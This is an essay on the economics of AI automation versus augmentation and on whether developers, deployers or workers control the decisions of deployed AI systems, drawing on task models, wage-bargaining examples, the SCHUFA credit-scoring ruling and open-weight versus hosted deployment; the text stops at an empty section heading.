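# Automation, augmentation and who controls the decisions of deployed AI systems

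## The claim and the parties it concerns

Economists who study workplace technology distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a worker's task, from augmentation, in which a technology helps workers do their tasks better or take on new ones. Most research on the distinction concerns wages and employment, but some economists also argue that automation concentrates power and augmentation disperses it. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this argument because the company that built an AI system often keeps running it for everyone who uses it. Whether a system automates or augments work might then indicate how much control that company keeps over the system's decisions.

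Two everyday deployments count against this idea. In the first, a firm has to match incoming invoices against its records. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), installs it on a server in its own building and lets it do the matching without a clerk. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) presents a system of this kind, built from three AI agents and tested on 1,980 synthetic cases. One agent read the document, another queried and updated the database, and a third made the final reconciliation. The system completed every case using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a graphics card costing about $10,000. It did equally well when it called GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers. Real invoices are probably messier than synthetic ones, and smaller versions of Qwen2.5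 did badly (the 3-billion-parameter one succeeded 13.9% of the time), but a firm could plausibly hand this work over entirely.

If it does, the clerk's task is gone. Alibaba need not know that the server exists, and it cannot alter, limit or switch off what runs there. Its only influence is what it built into the model before release. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, that after release it could neither add protections against determined attackers nor "revoke access". The warning was about misuse, but the same limits apply when the user is an honest firm processing invoices.

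A manager might ask a chatbot whether an employee deserves a promotion, read the answer and then decide. *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (Axios, 2025) reports a survey of 1,342 American managers in which 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it in making decisions about the people who report to them. A little over half of the managers using AI in personnel matters used ChatGPT. In the promotion example the chatbot replaces nobody, but it is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls and the manager reaches it over the internet. OpenAI can swap the model behind ChatGPT, change how it handles questions about personnel, or close the manager's account. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) argue in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that the conditions of cloud access to a model shape what people can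 build and on what terms. The conditions they list are the provider's own computers and catalogue of models, billing by the amount of text processed, uptime guarantees and rate limits.

So the invoice system displaces a worker but leaves its developer almost no say over decisions, while the assistant's developer has much more say even though the assistant displaces nobody. But OpenAI controls only the advice and its availability, and a manager who ignores the advice decides alone. Its influence depends on how closely the manager follows the advice. In the survey that Axios reported, 20% of managers said they let AI make decisions without human input, a use that no longer counts as assistance.

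### What the claim says

The claim is that the companies that develop AI systems keep more control over decisions when those systems take over people's work than when they help people do it.

The claim owes much to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), who argued in *The Turing Trap* that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on "those who control the technology". His full argument relies on the ownership of knowledge and concerns economic and political power in general, without singling out the companies that build AI.

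So "those who control the technology" could mean either the employer that buys a system and uses it in place of its staff or the company that built the system. The essay gives some support to both readings. Brynjolfsson describes those who replace workers as "entrepreneurs and executives" with access to capable machines, which sounds like employers. His list of those who gain also includes the "inventors, and architects of the new systems", which sounds like developers.

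Brynjolfsson's remark fits the invoice system well if it is about employers, but not if it is about developers. A clerk who loses work to the system becomes dependent on the firm, which controls the technology, while the developer, Alibaba, controls nothing on the firm's server. Evidence that automation strengthens employers against workers therefore does not show that it strengthens developers against anyone. The two readings coincide only where one company both builds and deploys a system. Brynjolfsson also presents concentration as possible rather than inevitable, arguing that moving knowledge out of human heads and into machines "enables (though does not demand)" it.

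### Four parties and one loan application

Talk of humans losing control to AI obscures that each decision involves several different people. At least four parties matter: the developer, which builds the model or system; the deployer, which puts it to use; the worker, who does the task with the system's help or used to do it without; and the person the decision affects.

European law already separates the developer from the deployer. The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). A "deployer" is whoever is "using an AI system under its authority". The Act excludes private, non-professional use from that definition, but for questions of control a private user is a deployer too. The Act also recognises "downstream providers", which build products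 around a model that may come from another company, so a single decision can have more than one developer behind it.

A case that reached the EU's highest court illustrates these roles. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that uses statistical methods to calculate how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA corresponds to the developer, the lender is the deployer, and OQ is the affected person. The worker would be a loan officer who opens the file, sees the score and signs the refusal letter.

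In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, had told OQ that its partners made the actual contractual decisions, and most people would probably also say that the loan officer or the bank decided. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and withheld the factors and their weights.

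The judges' reasoning was partly practical. If they had treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have decided nothing and so would not have owed OQ an explanation. The bank could not have provided one either, because it generally does not have the information. The CJEU was interpreting one article of one regulation, with the aim of closing a gap in legal protection, and did not offer a general theory of control. But the ruling does show that one party can formally make a decision while another determines the outcome, even when a human takes the last step.

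Newer lending systems can remove that last step. Upstart, an American company, supplies AI models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, and it reports that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". Loan officers are largely absent from this process, but lenders still have a role. According to the credit rating agency KBRA, lending partners use Upstart's technology to originate loans under their own underwriting standards. The developer therefore determines part of the outcome through its model, and the deployer determines part through its standards. This case fits the claim, since the developer of an automated system has a continuing role in its decisions. But SCHUFA had comparable influence over lending decisions that banks formally made themselves.

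### The basic terms

A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. For example, an accounts clerk's job includes the task of matching invoices to purchase orders. The distinction matters because a machine may take over one task in a job without taking over the others.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate automation and augmentation with examples from electrical work. A robot that installs cabling on its own automates the task. An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster at a job they still do, and fibre optics created new installation work. The stripper and fibre optics both count as augmentation in the broad sense, although the three economists put them in separate categories. They also note that most real technologies mix categories. Their definitions all describe the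 relation between a technology and workers. They don't specify who owns the robot, who can reprogram it, or whether its manufacturer can switch it off remotely.

Some definitions of augmentation do include control. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces, makes the difference between augmenting and replacing people's judgment depend on who has the right to decide. That is a reasonable concern when designing a workplace, but it makes the claim impossible to test. If a system counts as augmentation only when a human keeps the decision, then augmentation leaves decisions with humans by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. The framework is also mainly concerned with whether the worker or a supervisor gets to act on the AI's output, which is a division of authority inside the deploying firm. The claim has content only if the label depends on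 what happens to the worker's tasks and control is measured separately.

A deployer uses a hosted model through an account, and each request goes to someone else's machines. Deployers can instead download an open-weight model as a file, which they can run, modify and keep. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a study of data preparation for population research, reports that an institution running such a model on its own hardware keeps sensitive data in-house, pays nothing extra per query and isn't subject to a commercial provider's data policies.

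The two terms overlap when a company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it, which is common. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, and found that open-weight models handled about a third of usage by late 2025. Customers of such a service reach the model over the internet, so whoever runs the servers can cut them off, even if that host had no part in building the model.

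Running a model locally does not make a deployer independent either. Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, and found that influence over it had shifted towards hardware manufacturers, core maintainers and the distributor Hugging Face, which the program's founding team joined in February 2026. A firm with its own server doesn't need the model's developer to keep the model running, but it still relies on such companies for working software.

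### Work, income and decisions

People arguing about AI and power often conflate who does the work, who receives the income and who decides. These are easy to distinguish in the loan case. The officer handles the file for a salary, the bank earns the interest, and a score that is too low nearly always determines the outcome.

Income and control are especially easy to confuse because large developers tend to have both. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a deployer earns θ per unit of usage, pays the developer a licence fee *w* and keeps θ − *w*. Openness is a separate quantity that measures how far the information and rights the developer provides lower the deployer's cost of adapting the model. Changing the fee changes how the two companies split the revenue but does not change openness. A developer could charge heavily for a model that the deployer may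 rework freely, or give people free use of a chatbot whose behaviour it alone determines. Openness in this sense is closer than revenue to control over decisions, though not quite the same, since a deployer that can adapt a model cheaply may never do so.

Even if economists' evidence shows that automation moves income from wages to profits, it does not establish who controls a deployed system's decisions. The profits may go to the deployer, the developer or both, and even a developer that collects most of them may be unable to change any of the system's decisions after the sale.

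### What would count as evidence

The claim is about a tendency, so the invoice system and the manager's chatbot do not refute it. They also differ in two ways, since the invoice system automates and runs locally, while the chatbot advises and runs on the developer's servers. If the firm had sent its invoices to GPT-4.1 instead, OpenAI would have had much the same control over an automated process as it has over the manager's chatbot.

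The claim would be supported if, across many deployments, developers regularly had more control over automated systems than over assistive ones, in which a human receives the output and takes the final step. Control here means the ability to shape, change, limit or stop a system's decisions once it is in use. One practical test is whether the developer could, tomorrow, alter the next thousand decisions without the deployer's agreement. Supporters sensibly expect this pattern because, when a person reviews every output, a developer's change to the model affects decisions only as far as the reviewer goes along with it. Without a reviewer, the change affects decisions directly. If that is right, handing a task over completely should increase the developer's control even when the model and the servers stay the same.

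The absence of such a pattern would be evidence against the claim, and so would a pattern that disappears when hosted systems are compared only with hosted systems and local ones only with local ones. Usage figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate why the second possibility is a real risk. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77% of the transcripts from businesses that had built Claude into their own software showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, while the split was nearly even in conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic offers hosted access in both cases. A researcher who counted only the business transcripts would find a great deal of automation on servers outside the deployer's control, and might attribute the developer's control to the automation, even though the chat users are subject to the same degree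 of control.

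## How economists define automation and augmentation, and whether the two can be told apart

Comparing deployments in this way requires a rule for deciding which systems automate work and which augment it. The most exact rule comes from labour economists, who model production as a series of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use the example of a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and finding customers. Each task goes either to workers (labour) or to machines and software (capital), and new technology can change which tasks each performs.

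### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange all tasks along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, so its length is always 1. The further up the line a task lies, the better workers are at it compared with machines. Workers can do any task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, *I*. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines are cheaper wherever they can be used, so firms give machines every task below *I* and workers the rest.

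Automation is a rise in *I*, as when robots took over welding from people. A rise in *N* means new work for people, as when computers led to software development and database design. The line has a fixed length, so each new task at the top pushes an old one off the bottom, but little depends on this simplification. Some technology changes neither *I* nor *N* and only makes workers or machines more productive at the tasks they already have. Economists call this technology factor-augmenting, where the factors are labour and capital.

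Workers' pay depends on the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. It equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share of income. Replacing workers with cheaper machines raises output and therefore the demand for labour in the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. But it also reduces labour's share of income because workers do fewer of the tasks, which is the displacement effect. Automation can therefore raise or lower the demand for labour. New tasks always raise it because they increase both output and labour's share, the latter through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

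In the simplest case, every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending, so labour's share of income is the length of its stretch of the line, *N* − *I*. If *N* is 1, *I* is 0.4 and output is worth 100, labour receives 60% of income and the wage bill is 60. Suppose new machines then raise *I* to 0.5, which cuts labour's share to 50%. If output stayed at 100, the wage bill would fall to 50. Output has to rise by 20%, to 120, to keep the wage bill at 60 and, with the same number of workers, to keep average wages level. If output rises by less than that, workers earn less in total even though the economy produces more.

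A 20% rise is a lot to expect from a change that affects a tenth of the tasks. The gain comes entirely from machines costing less than workers in the tasks that are automated. In this simple version, with the stock of machines and the number of workers fixed, machines would have to do those tasks for about a sixth of what workers cost, on average. Automation that saves little can therefore hurt wages more than automation that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that displaces workers but saves little "so-so technologies", and one of their examples is automated customer service.

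Suppose instead that output had risen only to 110, with a wage bill of 55. If new tasks then raised *N* to 1.1, labour's stretch would again be 0.6 long and the wage bill would rise to 66, even without any extra output from the new tasks. A tool that only made workers faster would not change *N* − *I* or labour's share. In more general versions of the model, such a tool would change the share, but only slightly for realistic values.

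Nobody can observe *I* or *N* directly. To estimate how they have changed in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share, subtracted what changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain, and attributed the remainder to tasks shifting between workers and machines. They counted a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. On this measure, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement increased it by 0.47% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement grew to 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%.

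Separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries support this reading. But the method assumes competitive markets, so the remainder could include other things that affect labour's share, such as firms' power to set prices. It also captures only the net change in an industry that both automates some work and creates other work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) explicitly treats a rise in the automation threshold as the net shift from labour to capital after any new tasks. Such estimates are useful for studying a whole economy, but they cannot show whether a particular system has automated any work in the office where it is used.

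### Five categories of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues classify individual technologies more finely in the 2026 report that compared a cable-laying robot with a cable stripper. They define a technology as "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they ask which of five categories meets that definition.

| Category | Example | Labour's share of income | Value of workers' expertise |
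|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | About the same | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | About the same | Could rise or fall |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics, ethernet | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Could rise or fall | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents |

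They call only the creation of new tasks unambiguously pro-worker. A cable stripper lets an electrician finish sooner, but if the price of installation falls faster than the amount of work grows, electricians earn less. The oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Technicians gain, but the people who used to do that work may lose. Fibre optics needed installers with new skills, so there were no existing workers to undercut. But new work does not always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and pay was low because the skills were common or easy to learn.

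In everyday use, the word "augmentation" covers several of these categories without distinguishing them. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, warn against applying it to every technology that works alongside people. A better drill augments workers at drilling, but it can still lower their wages if customers don't want many more holes.

They also have evidence that the categories matter. Comparing 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, they found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. An additional 10% of new tasks was associated with an 8.5% relative rise in wages and a 26% rise in hours. Technologies that only made skilled workers more productive explained no more than a few percentage points of the differences in wage growth. These figures compare groups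 with one another, so they leave out any gain that automation brought to everyone.

If a company replaces the model in a system that already runs without workers, no task moves between workers and machines, so an economist would record only a capital-augmenting improvement. The new model might decide every case differently, but the classification would not show this, even though replacing the model is a developer's most direct intervention in an automated system.

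### A machine that gives the instructions

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with three imaginary tools for aircraft technicians. One, the AMT Assistant, recommends tests and repairs to trained technicians, who can then take on harder problems. Another, AMT Liftoff, prepares technicians to maintain spacecraft, work that almost nobody does yet.

The third tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors mounted on a hard hat to follow an inspection and guide the wearer through it. The wearer needs only basic skill with tools and a willingness to follow directions, not a certificate. A person does the manual work for now, though the Automator's makers hope that robots will eventually do it.

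The economists class the Automator as a pure automation tool, although a person carries out every physical step. The machine diagnoses the fault and chooses the repair, which were the parts of the job that required training. A machine can therefore direct a task that a person carries out. By contrast, a robot that lays cable on its own both decides how to do the work and does it, while a technician using the AMT Assistant does the repair and can judge the tool's advice.

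The task model cannot represent one party directing another, because it only assigns each task to labour or to capital. An economist can work around this by splitting maintenance into smaller tasks, including diagnosis, but the label then depends on how the tasks are divided. If replacing a fuel pump is a single task, a person still does it, and the Automator looks like an expertise-levelling tool because it lets people with less training do the work. If diagnosis and manual work are separate tasks, the machine has automated diagnosis. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly, and point out that the Automator would probably open the occupation to people who now do lower-paid work.

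The example also doesn't specify who decides the instructions the Automator gives people. An airline's engineers might write and revise the procedures on the airline's own computers, or the developer might do so remotely for every airline at once. The technicians would have the same tasks, skills and pay either way.

### Objections to the distinction

Several economists doubt that the distinction between automation and augmentation is useful. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". Their model has one industry, in which each unit of output requires one unit of each of two tasks. Anybody can do the common task, but only a minority of workers have the skill for the scarce one. Dividing the tasks between two people reduces output because they have to coordinate. Before AI arrives, firms therefore hire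 only skilled workers, who do both tasks, and everybody else earns a low wage outside the industry.

Suppose one worker in three has the scarce skill. Everyone has two hours to work, and an hour spent on a task yields one unit of it, so a skilled worker who does both tasks makes one unit of output. An hour outside the industry earns 0.25. Now suppose an AI system can do the scarce task at a cost of 0.2 per unit, but combining it with a worker wastes 30% of potential output. Any worker can spend both hours on the common task and make 1.4 units with the AI, of which 1.12 remains after paying for it. If competition between firms passes all of that on to workers, everyone earns 1.12. Before the AI, skilled workers earned at most 1 and the others earned 0.5. Automating the scarce skill has raised everyone's pay and opened the industry to the two-thirds of workers who lack the skill without creating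 any new tasks.

Something similar happened to taxi drivers. Would-be drivers in London typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets, until phones made the same knowledge free. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

The good outcome in their model depends on many workers lacking the scarce skill. If everybody already has it, automation can lower wages. The outcome also depends on the price of the AI. In the example above, if the price rose from 0.2 to about 0.64, the newcomers would earn no more than they did outside the industry. Agrawal and colleagues concede that the owners of AI might have enough market power to capture the gains.

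The model is only a limited objection to classifying systems, because it begins with an AI system that automates one of two tasks. In a footnote, the three economists "take the distinction as given" and add that any blurriness in the line would count against the distinction. They argue mainly against inferring harm to workers in general from the automation of one group's skill. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this argument. They report that employment of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. They decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it devalued what existing drivers knew, but they acknowledge that new drivers and passengers benefited. Neither group of economists disputes that software took over navigation, but they disagree about whose gains and losses should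 determine whether a technology is pro-worker.

In 2026, Gans critiqued the pro-worker report. He sees a paradox in its definition, since expertise commands a high price when few people have it, but a technology that expands workers' capabilities tends to make it common. Education also makes expertise more common. Literate people lost an advantage when everybody learned to read, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Gans adds that a technology's consequences are hard to predict. An AI teaching aid, which the report presents as pro-worker, might help existing teachers or allow many more people to teach.

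Despite the apparent paradox, capabilities can expand while expertise stays scarce if the work is new and demand for it grows faster than the supply of people who can do it, as with spacecraft maintenance. But the scarcity may not last, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves imagine a later version of AMT Liftoff that brings in competitors to the technicians trained on the first. Gans therefore has a strong case against treating "pro-worker" as a fixed property of a tool, but a weaker one against describing what the tool does. An observer does not need to know what will happen to teachers' salaries to see whether an AI teaching aid marks the homework that a teacher used to mark.

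In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy, particularly on demand. Fertiliser does not take over any farm task, but it can put farm workers out of a job. If it doubled the crop that each worker could raise and people bought only 20% more food, farms would need 40% fewer workers. Cash machines, by contrast, took over part of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers in the United States rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine*. Drawing on an essay by David Oks, Tadepalli attributes the later decline in teller numbers to the iPhone, which made mobile banking possible and reduced the need for branches.

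The banking figures also show how to answer the objection. According to a passage from Oks's essay quoted in the Hacker News discussion *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, partly because of deregulation. These two changes roughly cancel out. The cash machine took over work inside the branch, and the expansion of branches created work elsewhere. Predicting how many tellers banks will employ requires both facts, but the first is enough to classify the machine.

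Tadepalli grants that the task model draws a clear line between automation and augmentation, but says the line makes sense only if everything else in the economy stays fixed. Economists hold everything else fixed to isolate a direct effect. The equations in *Tasks At Work* separate a technology's direct effect on a group's tasks from higher productivity, shifts between industries and "ripple effects", which arise when displaced workers compete for other people's tasks. The direct effect is also the relevant one for claims about who controls a system's decisions, because indirect effects, such as fertiliser sending farm workers to the city, have no bearing on who can change the technology.

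Some cases remain hard to classify despite this reply. Tadepalli treats the iPhone as a technology that automates nothing. But customers can now deposit a cheque by photographing it, and the bank's software does part of what a teller used to do. One could reasonably say that mobile banking automated part of the teller's task and handed another part to the customer. Classifying a system therefore requires first specifying the task, because people who have different tasks in mind can disagree about the label even when they agree about the facts.

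### Who decides and who acts

Engineers rank automation on a different kind of scale, one that comes closer to the question of control. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale adapted from the work of Endsley and Kiris. At level 1 a person decides and acts without AI. At level 2 the AI makes suggestions. At level 3 it may do the work, but nothing takes effect until a person approves. At level 4 it decides and acts unless a person vetoes it, and at level 5 it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. Choudhuri and colleagues call the step from level 2 to level 3 the action boundary, because the AI starts producing the work, and the step from level 3 to level 4 the decision-making boundary, because approval becomes optional.

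They applied the scale to written answers from 448 programmers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI in their work. Most accepted AI that produced work under their oversight. Programmers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf, while those who identified strongly with a task were less likely to let it make the decisions. These are stated preferences at one company, but they suggest that people see letting AI do the work and letting it make the decisions as giving up two different things.

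The engineers' levels do not match the economists' categories. An AI system that writes code a programmer must approve is at level 3, because a person still makes the decision, but an economist would say it has automated the writing of the code. The scale has no level for the Aviation Maintenance Automator, where the machine decides and the person acts. The Automator would fit an alternative scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues, which rates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting separately. It would score high on everything except acting. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred a single scale because it makes very different kinds of software work comparable.

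Both schemes describe how a person and a machine divide the work, and neither includes the company that built the machine. The invoice system would be at level 5 whether it ran on the firm's own server or on the developer's. A high level of automation therefore means that the user has given up decisions, but it does not indicate who, if anyone, has gained control of them.

### Definitions with control built in

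Some definitions make human control a condition of augmentation. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that a redesigned workflow must meet: it should produce lasting net value, keep meaningful human control, assign clear responsibility for errors and recovery, help workers learn, preserve their career paths and give their jobs purpose. Meaningful control means that people have the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors and override decisions, and can carry on working when the system is unavailable.

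Like the workplace-design framework described earlier, this definition makes part of the claim about developers true automatically. Workers who can recognise and override a bad output, and who can manage without the system, are largely protected if its developer changes what it produces or cuts off access to it. So any system that gives its developer a lot of control in these ways will tend to fail the test for augmentation. Under the six conditions, for example, the German credit score would never have augmented the bank's staff, because they lacked the information to challenge it, and so it would no longer count as evidence against the claim.

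Even so, the rest of the claim remains open. A developer could still alter advice that workers review competently and choose to accept. The six conditions also imply nothing about how much control developers have over systems that replace workers, the other half of the comparison.

Wu and colleagues sensibly want to stop employers from describing a system as augmentation when a person merely clicks "approve", and their conditions are more informative about a workplace than a count of tasks. But the conditions are hard to apply quickly. In Singapore, 28.5% of firms reported having adopted AI, and firms more often reported redesigning roles (18.9%) than reducing headcount (6.2%). Wu and colleagues regard these figures as grounds for cautious optimism, but they say that establishing the effects on learning, careers and purpose would require repeated measurement over time. Anyone testing the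 claim with their definition would therefore have to wait years to classify most deployments.

Economists can take control into account when they judge particular tools, even if their categories leave it out. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners that breaks work orders into prompts, recommends products and techniques, and uses computer vision to check the result. If the work falls short of the contract, the assistant redirects the cleaner. They consider it potentially pro-worker. They do not describe Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, that way, although they guess that its technology is not very different. In their view, the tools differ in intention, because Empowerment Companion supports workers' autonomy while Amazon Flex enforces central control.

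That may well be right about how the two tools treat workers, but it depends on Amazon's control as an employer. If another company had built the app and sold it outright, drivers might feel just as closely supervised, even though the developer would have no say in firing them.

### A definition that leaves control out

The claim can be tested using the basic meanings of both terms. Automation means taking over a worker's task, and augmentation means helping workers do their tasks better or take on new ones. Each label applies to a specific task and group of workers, and describes the system's direct effect, whatever later happens to wages or employment. A system can fit either label regardless of whose judgement prevails or who can alter the system.

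The same tool can therefore both automate and augment. The US patent office has a search tool called More Like This, which suggests documents similar to those an examiner has already found relevant. Examiners used to spend up to a full day sifting through thousands of documents for a single application. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because it gives examiners more time for evaluation. Tadepalli objects that the verdict depends on whether the office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners. At the level of tasks, the tool automates part of the searching and augments the examiner who evaluates the application, whatever the office decides about hiring.

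The same approach clarifies promises from AI companies. Tadepalli quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in May 2026 that the company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people". If OpenAI keeps that promise, workers will retain their tasks and do them better, but the company could still run all of those tools on servers it controls.

For questions about decisions, the task to classify is the final step, the act that puts a decision into effect. A system is assistive for that decision if a person takes the final step, even if software has automated all the work before it. This can be observed without judging whether the person exercised real discretion. In the German case, SCHUFA's software automated the assessment of creditworthiness, but a loan officer who signed the refusal would still have taken the final step, so the system was assistive. For most of Upstart's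 loans, no person takes that step, so its system is automated. How much either company could change the outcome is a separate question. Anthropic's usage figures classify exchanges with a model by a different rule, so they are only a rough guide to whether a worker has lost a task.

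## What each does to workers' bargaining power, and who gains what they lose

A worker's pay depends partly on demand for the tasks they do, which the task model describes, and partly on negotiation. A negotiated wage reflects each side's fallback, which is what that side would get if the talks failed. Economists call this the outside option. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of what the two sides produce together, through a better fallback or a stronger position in the negotiation. A machine can therefore change a wage before anyone installs it, because the option of using it can improve the employer's fallback.

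### How a negotiated wage responds

Suppose a worker and an employer together produce something worth *y*. Without an agreement, the worker falls back on something worth *b*, such as another job or unemployment benefit, and the employer on something worth *f*, such as leaving the post empty. By agreeing they create a surplus of *y* − *b* − *f*. If the worker obtains a share β of it, the wage is

*w* = *b* + β(*y* − *b* − *f*).

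With *y* = 100, *b* = 40, *f* = 10 and β = 0.5, the surplus is 50, the worker earns 65 and the employer keeps 35. If a machine comes onto the market that would leave the employer with 40 after paying for it, the surplus shrinks to 20 and the wage falls to 50. The employer has no reason to install the machine, because the employer now keeps 50 by employing the worker.

If a tool instead raises *y* to 130 and leaves *f* at 10, the worker's wage rises to 80 and the employer again keeps 50. The employer gains as much from a machine it never uses as from a tool that adds 30 to output, but its whole gain from the machine comes out of the worker's pay.

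| Situation | *y* | *b* | *f* | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Machine available but not installed | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Tool makes the worker more productive | 130 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| The same tool also makes the worker easy to replace | 130 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Other employers automate similar jobs | 100 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

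The last two rows complicate the contrast between automation and augmentation. If a tool lets a newcomer do the job almost as well as a veteran, hiring a newcomer becomes a better fallback for the employer. In this example, the veteran is worse off than before the tool arrived if *f* exceeds 40. A worker whose own job no machine can do will still lose pay if machines take the jobs she could have moved to.

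Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the threat of automation into a model of the American economy. Each firm with a vacancy draws a random cost of automating it, automates if the cost is low enough, and otherwise looks for a worker. Because an unfilled vacancy might still be automated later, the firm has something to fall back on when it negotiates with an applicant. Firms are more inclined to automate in a boom, which holds wages back just when a shortage of workers should push them up. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to data from 1985 to 2018 and estimated that, without this threat, labour market tightness (vacancies per unemployed person) would fluctuate 36% less relative to wages. They also found that when computing equipment became cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation.

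When *f* rises by 1, the wage falls by β, so workers who obtain a larger share of the surplus lose more from a threat of automation. If a union raised β to 0.7, the worker in the example would earn 75 without the machine and 54 with it. That is still more than 50, but the machine lowers the wage by 21 rather than 15. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found this pattern in American survey data. Jobs that machines could do paid less even where employers had not adopted the machines, and the effect was stronger in labour markets with more union members.

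German evidence suggests the opposite. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimated that workers at the average manufacturer received 79 cents for each euro of additional output they produced between 1997 and 2018. To isolate the effect of robots, Byambasuren predicted each German area's exposure from robot use in other rich European countries, which local German conditions are unlikely to have influenced. Greater exposure increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in areas of East Germany where unions were weaker. One possible reason is that a strong union can stop an employer from carrying out the threat, so that *f* rises less. In the paper's own model, Byambasuren emphasises whether unions bargain jointly or separately for routine and other workers. The two studies use different measures in different bargaining systems, and leave open whether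 unions make workers more or less vulnerable to the threat of automation.

### When a developer sells the machine

The example so far has left out the developer who sells the machine. Suppose the machine does work worth 70 to the employer and the developer charges 30. The employer's fallback is then worth 40, which is the value that cut the wage to 50. A developer with no competitors might charge 60 instead. The employer's fallback would then be worth only 10, as it was before the machine, and the wage would return to 65, so a high price for the machine protects the worker.

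The developer sells nothing in either case, because the employer does better by keeping the worker. The worker produces 100 and would accept as little as 40, so the employer could keep up to 60 by hiring. A machine that does work worth 70 beats that only if it costs less than 10. If a better machine does work worth 110, its developer can charge almost 50 and still make the sale. The employer then keeps slightly over 60, up from 35 originally. The worker leaves for the fallback of 40 and loses 25, which is almost exactly what the employer gains. The developer's revenue comes from the difference between the 110 the machine produces and the 60 the employer could keep by hiring the worker at 40.

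Even a developer without competitors can collect what workers lose only if the employer has no workers to go back to. The gain can also go to customers. If every firm in the industry replaces its workers with the same machine, competition may force each to cut its prices until little of the saving is left.

National figures cannot separate these recipients. According to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), the share of American income going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7% while labour's share fell. Axios gives the example of car factories, where robots now do most of the heavy work and more of the return from each car goes to shareholders of the car company, which is the deployer. Axios also attributes part of the shift to weaker unions and globalisation.

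Income is also separate from control, as in the loan case. A developer that collects its 50 may have no further say over the machine.

### Automation and the loss of good jobs

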